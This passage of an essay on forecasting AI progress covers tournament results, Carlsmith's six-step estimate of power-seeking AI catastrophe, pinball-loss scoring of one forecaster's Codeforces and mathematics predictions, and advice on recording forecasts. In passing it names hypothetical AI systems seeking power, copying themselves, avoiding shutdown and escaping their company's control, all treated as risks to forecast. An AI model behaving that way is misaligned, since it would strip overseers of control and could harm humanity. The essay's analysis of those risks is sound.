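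None of these milestones has been reached, so nobody can score the medians. The best check so far is on *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. In April 2026 the group estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. In November it estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Todd rates the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. It even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting the figure at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

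That is a good result for a careful forecast, but one scenario isn't enough to show that the care caused it. Kokotajlo and Lifland already believed AI would progress fast. A quick guess from people with the same beliefs might have done equally well.

### Why well-known predictions look too optimistic

Some forecasters underestimated AI progress, but others overestimated it. Jessica Taylor collects predictions about AI every year and checks the ones that have come due. Of the 12 evaluated in her *2025 in AI predictions*, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were wrong or probably wrong. All of those ten except her own had overestimated progress.

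The misses include Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and a prediction that AI would score 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was about half that. Another miss came from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who expected 2025 to bring AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor found no strong sign that this had happened.

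Taylor points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive soon. This alone could produce most of her result. Suppose that 100 people each name the year when AI will reach some milestone, and that it happens in 2026. Ten people say 2025, ten say 2026 and eighty say later. At the end of 2025, someone who collects predictions about that year will find ten, all too early, even though most of the 100 will turn out to be too late.

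Surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a survey that asked for test scores at the end of 2025, the same year that Taylor examined. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and close on the two remaining tests. The typical forecaster was therefore about right or underestimated progress in 2025, while most of the well-known predictions for that year overestimated it.

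Todd's scores may be skewed the other way. If a forecast for December 2026 is too slow, that can become clear months early, when AI passes the predicted score, but nobody can be sure a forecast is too fast until December. Anyone who checks in October will therefore find more of the slow errors. This can't explain the misses on forecasts for the end of 2025, or a forecast of 2054 for a problem that AI has already solved, but it may make the overall pattern look stronger than it is.

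Scoring by deadline can also hide which forecast was closer. One prediction that Taylor marked false gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. It missed by a little over eight months. The survey's forecast of 2054 missed by 28 years, but it would not appear on a list of failed predictions about 2025.

### Months of argument about catastrophe

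Forecasts of catastrophe can't be scored in this way, but researchers can see what happens when people work on them for months. The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence that such forecasts are unreliable. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament lasted four months. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked within their own group of experts or superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

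By the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2.1% and 0.4%. Only the expert's forecast therefore puts the 10th percentile date for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity in this century. Neither group moved much towards the other, although the participants had exchanged millions of words.

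At least one side must have been badly wrong about the risk, and four months of careful work did not show which. People can still have good reasons for failing to agree, such as evidence that is hard to put into words.

The tournament's short-term questions were meant to help with that. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

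| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. This doesn't show that the experts are also more likely to be right about catastrophe, because the two groups performed equally well across all the questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters did better on other questions, such as those about clean technology, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. The experts expected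 hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

The institute also found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards either high or low estimates of the danger from AI. A person's record on questions about the next three years is therefore a poor guide to whether to believe their date for a catastrophe.

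The typical tournament participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant above five-sixths of the others. The tournament had no group that answered quickly and stopped, so it can't show whether the months of argument also improved accuracy.

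### Does more thought change the risk people see?

AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had thought about the effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. According to AI Impacts, those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Worried people may choose to think about it more, so this doesn't show that thinking raises the estimate. It does suggest that the 5% isn't just a first reaction that people would abandon after some reading.

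Quick answers from people outside the field are much less stable. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

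A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, the adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier, studied the gap between its worried participants, who put the risk by 2100 at 20%, and its sceptical ones, who put it at 0.12%. The 22 participants had to look for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Neither side changed its forecasts much during the project.

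The worried and sceptical groups came much closer when the institute gave them a longer period and a broader definition. The worried group gave a 40% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a drastic fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptical group gave 30%. The broader definition accounts for some of the change. Still, many of the sceptics seem to think that serious harm from AI is quite possible but very far off. For these sceptics, a single probability by 2100 had made a disagreement about dates look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous. Three dates and the chance that the event ever happens would have shown that the disagreement was about dates.

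### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to reason through the risk is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically in the world becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
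| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. A reader who disagrees only with the third step, and would put it at 80% instead of 40%, can double the total to about 10% without redoing the rest, which isn't possible with Skade's quick dates.

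However, small errors accumulate in this method. If each of the six numbers is too low by a fifth of its true value, their product is only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of what it should be. Someone who slightly underestimates the probability of every step will therefore be far too optimistic, and adding more steps makes this worse. The list can also leave out routes to catastrophe that skip a step.

About a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%. This moved his 10th percentile date from after 2070, if it existed at all, to before 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put his argument to a group of superforecasters, who gave an overall risk well below his original 5%, even though they had the same steps and detailed arguments in front of them.

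### What readers gain from a careful forecast

So far, the evidence that care makes AI forecasts more accurate is weak. The clearest advantage of a careful forecast is that other people can find its mistakes, whereas a bare list of guesses gives them little to check. One reader of the robotics worker's predictions complained that they couldn't learn anything from them, because the post gave neither evidence nor any reason to trust the writer. The writer agreed that the predictions were speculation and had hoped for comments such as "this part is off", but few people offered any.

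Readers noticed an error in LEAP's first report because the institute had published the exact survey question, and the institute corrected it (see the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*). The report had said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. An expert who thought 23% of the panel would choose it should have answered 23%, whether they were 99% sure of that or only 51% sure.

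Careful forecasters can also correct themselves quickly, as the AI Futures Project did in November. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. But it is hard to tell which evidence moved a survey's median.

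Readers of the AI Futures Project can often, but not always, tell why its forecasts changed. In November the group couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why its model had failed, but in April it listed each change and its size. Anyone who thought Kokotajlo had been too impressed by Anthropic's new model could change the required task length from one year back to three on the group's website and see how much later the Automated Coder would arrive.

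## Scoring, revising and labelling a quick forecast

Readers can't check the reasoning behind a bare list of dates, but they can still score the dates when the events happen. Skade's Codeforces forecast was the first to be tested. It gave nine months, 2.5 years and 11.5 years for an AI to reach a rating of 4000. About six months after he posted it, an OpenAI system won the ICPC programming finals. Skade guessed that this was "sorta equivalent" to a rating of 4000, because the system had won by a significant margin. If he was right, the event came about three months before his 10th percentile date.

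The finals gave 139 university teams five hours to solve 12 problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system solved all 12. It solved 11 at the first attempt and the hardest at the ninth. The best human team solved 11.

### Pinball loss and the interval score

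Pinball loss is a penalty for a stated percentile. Let *q* be the stated date and *y* the date of the event, both in years from the forecast, and let *τ* be the percentile as a fraction, such as 0.1 for the 10th. The loss is

(1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if the event comes before the stated date, and

*τ* × (*y* − *q*) if it comes after.

For a 10th percentile date, the loss is 0.9 for each year the event comes before the stated date and 0.1 for each year it comes after. Moving the date one day later therefore adds 0.9 days to the loss if the event has already happened by then, and saves 0.1 days if it hasn't. These balance on average only when the chance that it has happened is 10%, so the forecaster does best by giving the true 10th percentile. The same reasoning gave the same date for the precaution that was nine times as bad to finish late as early.

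With the event at 0.5 years, Skade's losses are as follows.

| Percentile | Stated date | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.75 years | 0.9 × 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 50th | 2.5 years | 0.5 × 2 | 1.0 |
| 90th | 11.5 years | 0.1 × 11 | 1.1 |

The total is 2.325. The early date is the one people would notice he had missed, but it contributes less than a tenth of the total. The median and the late date contribute far more because they were years away from what happened.

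The interval score applies only to the range. For an 80% interval, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the event fell outside. (In general, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, which here is 0.2.) Skade's interval was 10.75 years wide and missed by 0.25 years, so he scores 10.75 + 2.5 = 13.25, and a lower score is better. Adding the losses for the two outer dates and multiplying by ten gives the same number. Because a wider range raises the score, a forecaster can't get a good score just by giving a range of a thousand years.

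A score like 13.25 or 2.325 means little until someone else forecasts the same event. If a rival had forecast 0.5, 1.5 and 5 years, the rival's total pinball loss would have been 0.95, much better than Skade's. But if the event had taken ten years, the rival would have lost 9.7 and Skade only about 4.8. Skade's wide range, which increased his loss when the event came early, would have limited it if the event had come late.

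### What one early result can tell a reader

A well-calibrated forecaster sees one event in ten come before its 10th percentile date, so one early result is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Skade's dates generally run late, so late that 30% of events come before his 10% dates. The early result is three times as likely if that is true. It raises the reader's 20% to

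0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 43%.

The reader should now take the possibility seriously, but should still think it more likely than not that nothing is wrong with the dates.

Skade had also published three forecasts, and any of the three events could have come early. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would come before its 10% date was 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. None of the 10% dates was less than nine months away, so the only event anyone could have scored at six months was a surprisingly early one, and good forecasts would take longer to confirm.

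### Whether an AI has reached 4000

All of this depends on Skade's guess that winning the ICPC was like having a Codeforces rating of 4000. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge points out that the ICPC is for teams, while people compete on Codeforces alone. The ICPC is also for university students, and many of the best competitors on Codeforces have left university. A rating of 4000 was higher than any human's at the end of 2024, when the top rating was 3985, according to the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*.

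No AI seems to have reached a rating of 4000 on Codeforces itself, and the site's rules may be the main reason. In *GrandCode* (2026), Li, Sun and colleagues note that Codeforces has policies against AI-generated content and that accounts suspected of using AI face removal. Their system entered three live rounds in March 2026 and finished ahead of every human in each. It used a different account each time, so none could build up a long record. Two of the rounds were in the division for lower-rated contestants, although they report that the system also beat some of the site's top-ranked players.

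Researchers can estimate a rating without an account. *Solvita* (2026), which describes another programming system, places the AI in the final standings of a contest and looks for the rating that would explain its rank. The method uses the Elo model, familiar from chess, in which the chance that a person rated *R* finishes ahead of a player rated *r* is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*r* − *R*)/400)).

A player rated 4000 should therefore beat one rated 3600 ten times out of eleven. The headline of *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500* (2026), from the Chinese news portal NetEase, puts the system's rating above 3500. The researchers warn that their estimate is not an official rating.

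Today's models are probably stronger. Another NetEase report, *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), describes a test with a problem from a top-division round held on November 21. Of 519 contestants, only the winner, who was rated 3659, solved it, almost 110 minutes into the contest. Five days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 12.5 minutes to write a program that gave the right answer in every small case the testers could check. The comparison favors the AI, because it had one problem to solve while the contestants had seven, and the testers didn't submit its program to Codeforces. Still, it is hard to believe that such a system is much weaker than the best humans.

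Other contests suggest other dates. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports on the July 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter the division for exact algorithms. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 informatics olympiad for school students, where the best human scored 498.27.

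| What counts as a rating of 4000 | Date | Skade's total pinball loss | Inside his 80% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating every team at the ICPC | September 2025 | 2.33 | No, too early |
| Finishing first in three live Codeforces rounds | March 2026 | 1.83 | Yes |
| Beating the top humans at the AtCoder finals | July 2026 | 1.66 | Yes |
| An official Codeforces rating of 4000 | Not by early December 2026 | At least 1.08 | Yes, if it happens by September 2036 |

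So Skade's forecast missed only on the criterion he chose afterwards. To his credit, he chose the one that made him look worst, but a forecaster who wanted to look good could have waited for the official rating.

The choice also determines whose forecast scored better. In about April 2025, traders on the play-money market *Top score on codeforces by an AI model* gave a 72% chance that an AI would score at least 4000 by the end of the year, while Skade gave 10%. If the ICPC win counts, the squared error is 0.08 for the traders and 0.81 for Skade. If only a rating counts, it is 0.52 for the traders and 0.01 for Skade.

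Manifold's question required an AI company to announce and verify a rating above 3985 by December 31, 2025. A rule this precise prevents arguments, but it makes the answer depend partly on what companies announce and what Codeforces allows, not just on ability. The meaning of a rating can also change. A user called DNR posted on Codeforces that cheaters using AI had beaten tourist, one of the site's most famous competitors, in two top-division rounds in a row, and concluded that ratings "don't have much value any more". Someone replied that it was better to wait, since the site had not finished removing cheaters from the results. Ratings measure people against each other, so if many opponents are secretly using AI, a rating of 4000 no longer indicates the same ability as it did when Skade wrote his forecast.

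A forecaster can't foresee every such problem, but can name a substitute test in advance. "A Codeforces rating of 4000 or, if the site bars AI, first place in three top-division rounds in a row" would have been enough here.

### The mathematics forecast

Skade's forecast for mathematics may also be tested soon. He gave a 10% chance that by March 2027 the world's best mathematicians would consider an AI better at mathematical research than the best human mathematician. His median was September 2032.

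Mathematicians' opinions moved quickly in late 2026. After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", comparing it to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). On November 20, Aaronson (2026) wrote about the proof that Levent Alpöge had obtained with Anthropic's models, which came with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The night before, someone at dinner had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away, and he had replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. A week later, Yates (2026) predicted that people would look back on the proof as "the moment when we realised that AI had overtaken humans" (*The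 fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

These statements come close to what Skade required, but they are the views of individuals. The nearest thing to a panel of the world's best mathematicians is the group of 25 Fields Medal winners who signed a declaration in September. They complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, 2026). That is an objection to what the companies want from mathematics, and someone can make it whether or not they think AI is the better mathematician. Ben Green opened a Royal Society meeting on the future of the subject by speaking of a possible golden age and warning that "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026), but he wasn't discussing who is better either.

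People could also disagree about what "better at research" means. An AI that proves the most famous conjectures has clearly surpassed people at proving theorems, but research also includes deciding which questions are worth asking. Someone could settle Skade's forecast by asking the 25 medallists his question.

If we count November 2026 as the date, the event came after about 1.67 years, four months before Skade's 10th percentile date. His losses are 0.3 for the early date, 2.92 for the median and 2.63 for the late date. The total of 5.85 is two and a half times his loss for Codeforces, but only because the mathematics dates were further away. We can also calculate pinball loss from the logarithms of the waiting times, so that it depends on how many times too long or too short each forecast wait was. On that scale Skade loses 1.48 for Codeforces and 1.20 for mathematics, so his mathematics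 forecast was slightly better.

On the generous reading of both events, two of the three events he forecast happened before his 10% dates. If the three were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see at least two happen that early about 3% of the time. They aren't independent, so the real figure is higher. On the strict reading, neither event has happened yet and his dates look fine. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a similar problem with a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer the forecaster thought this prediction had clearly failed, but then checked and found the result more ambiguous.

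### Scoring an event that may never come

Pinball loss can't be calculated without a date for the event, and an AI catastrophe may never happen. The forecaster can still score the probability of a catastrophe by a particular year. Assuming a constant hazard rate, Skade's dates for the sun imply a 6% chance that it would have started to "get eaten" by December 2026. It hasn't, so the squared error is about 0.004. A forecast of 20% would score 0.04, and a forecast of 0% would score zero. These differences are too small to separate good forecasters from bad ones for decades, and a catastrophe may leave nobody alive to score the forecasts.

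It therefore makes sense to publish dates for a few earlier events alongside those for the catastrophe, as Skade did. The forecaster can then see whether AI is moving faster or slower than expected. The earlier events don't test the catastrophe forecast directly, and in the 2022 tournament accuracy on short-term questions had almost no connection with estimates of long-term risk.

### How far to move the dates

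In about October 2025, Skade took the ICPC result as such a warning and published his dates of 1, 3.3 and 18 years for a Dyson sphere. They can't be compared directly with his dates for the sun, because he also changed the event and the conditions.

The passing of time explains almost none of the difference. If Skade had kept the old event and learned only that the sun was still there seven months later, constant hazard rates would put his new dates 2.7, 11.7 and 36.7 years away. The rest of the difference must come from the new event, the new condition or a new view of AI.

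A simple example shows how much the Codeforces surprise could justify by itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks two worlds are equally likely, a fast one where the chance of the sun event is 10% a year and a slow one where it is 3%. Together, these give a median of 12 years, like Skade's. Suppose also that an ICPC win within six months had a 12% chance in the fast world and a 2% chance in the slow one. The average is 7%, about what Skade's Codeforces dates imply. After the win, the forecaster should be 86% sure of living in the fast world. The median then falls from 12 years to about 8, which is a large change for one contest result but much smaller than a fall to 3.3 years.

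Skade also concluded from the win that competitive programming takes less general intelligence than he had thought. This should have limited how far he moved the dates, because a skill that needs little general intelligence could appear early even in the slow world. If the win was only twice as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, the median falls to just under 10 years.

A reader objected to the whole inference because AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had surpassed humans years earlier, and the reader didn't think one more superhuman skill was news. The reader was more impressed by that summer's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary language. AI is easy to train on programming because a computer can check whether a program works. Judging a written proof is less clear-cut, so success there suggests that the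 same training could work for many more real tasks.

Skade answered that he had to update, because "that's just law of probability", but agreed that someone who had already expected superhuman programming by then might not need to change much. Both positions make sense. Skade had given the event about a 7% chance within six months, while the traders who had put 72% on a 4000 score by December had much less to learn from it. The reader's point about proofs is a good reason to give some surprises more weight than others. Skade agreed that the ICPC was not the only reason for his new dates. He had mainly wanted to show that writing predictions down had been useful to him, not to explain all his reasons.

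The new 10% date passed in October 2026, and no AI can build a Dyson sphere. Skade had given that outcome a 90% chance, so it is no reason to abandon the forecast. But his October 2025 curve is now in its steepest part, where the hazard rate is about 26% a year. Few people who remember only the "3.3 years" would realize that accepting this curve now means giving about a 23% chance that an AI will gain this ability in the next twelve months.

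### Why to keep dated records

Skade could see how his views had changed because he had his old numbers, but others have to reconstruct theirs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a comment in late 2025 because some people thought his timelines had changed a lot, while he thought they had changed only moderately. His median for AI fully automating AI research had moved from about January 2032 to January 2034 over the year, and his 25th percentile from about July 2028 to July 2030. But he had worked out the earlier figures partly from an old comment, and wasn't sure he would have given those exact numbers for that milestone in January 2025.

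The size of the change is therefore uncertain. If his true median at the start of the year had been 2030, it would have moved by four years instead of two, and the people he was correcting would have been partly right.

Greenblatt also gave dates for an easier milestone, AI that speeds up research as much as having a company's staff work ten times faster would. His median for that was January 2032, the same as his old median for full automation. Someone who remembered only "Greenblatt, 2032" could conclude that he hadn't changed his mind.

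He thought that keeping records might anchor him to his earlier dates, and that someone who is updating properly should "slide around a bunch" and be somewhat inconsistent with their past self. The simplest protection is to write the new dates before looking up the old ones. One reader suggested that he reply to the comment every year with his latest dates, and another preferred a new post each year with links to the earlier ones. Skade similarly linked to his update at the top of the original post.

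Written predictions about details can also help forecasters find their mistakes. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher reports having expected AI to manage easy-to-check software tasks about four times as long as those on METR's tests. The gap now seems to be about twentyfold, and the researcher could find the mistake in an earlier post. With only a median date, they could have seen that they had expected progress to be too slow, but not which part of their reasoning was wrong.

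### What to write beside a quick take

A forecaster who has spent twenty minutes on the dates can spend one more on a label.

- The event, with a test that a stranger could apply and a substitute in case the test stops working.
- The conditions, and the chance that the event ever happens.
- The date of writing, with the forecast in calendar years so that nobody has to count from it.
- The minutes spent, and any forecasts you had read first.
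- One or two things that would move the dates, and in which direction.

The forecaster in the earlier example could write: "I made this forecast on January 1, 2027, in about twenty minutes, after reading two other forecasts. I think there is a 20% chance that AI ever kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If it does, I think there is a 10% chance that it happens by 2030, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2095. These dates assume no other conditions. An AI that escapes its company's control would move them earlier, and a treaty with inspections would move them later." If the forecaster changes the event afterwards, the old wording should stay visible. Skade replaced "earth" with "sun" in the post itself, and readers can tell only from the comments.

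### How to read someone else's

- Use the early date to decide how soon a precaution should be ready, and the distance between the dates to see how unsure the forecaster is.
- Treat nearby years as equal. A quick take can't tell a median of 2037 from one of 2040.
- Assume that the real range is wider than the stated one, and ignore any first-year risk that you had to calculate from the dates yourself.
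- Don't count two forecasts as independent if one forecaster had read the other's.
- Ask for reasons if you would act differently depending on the answer, if someone you trust equally is decades away, or if the dates have moved and you can't tell whether the event moved with them.
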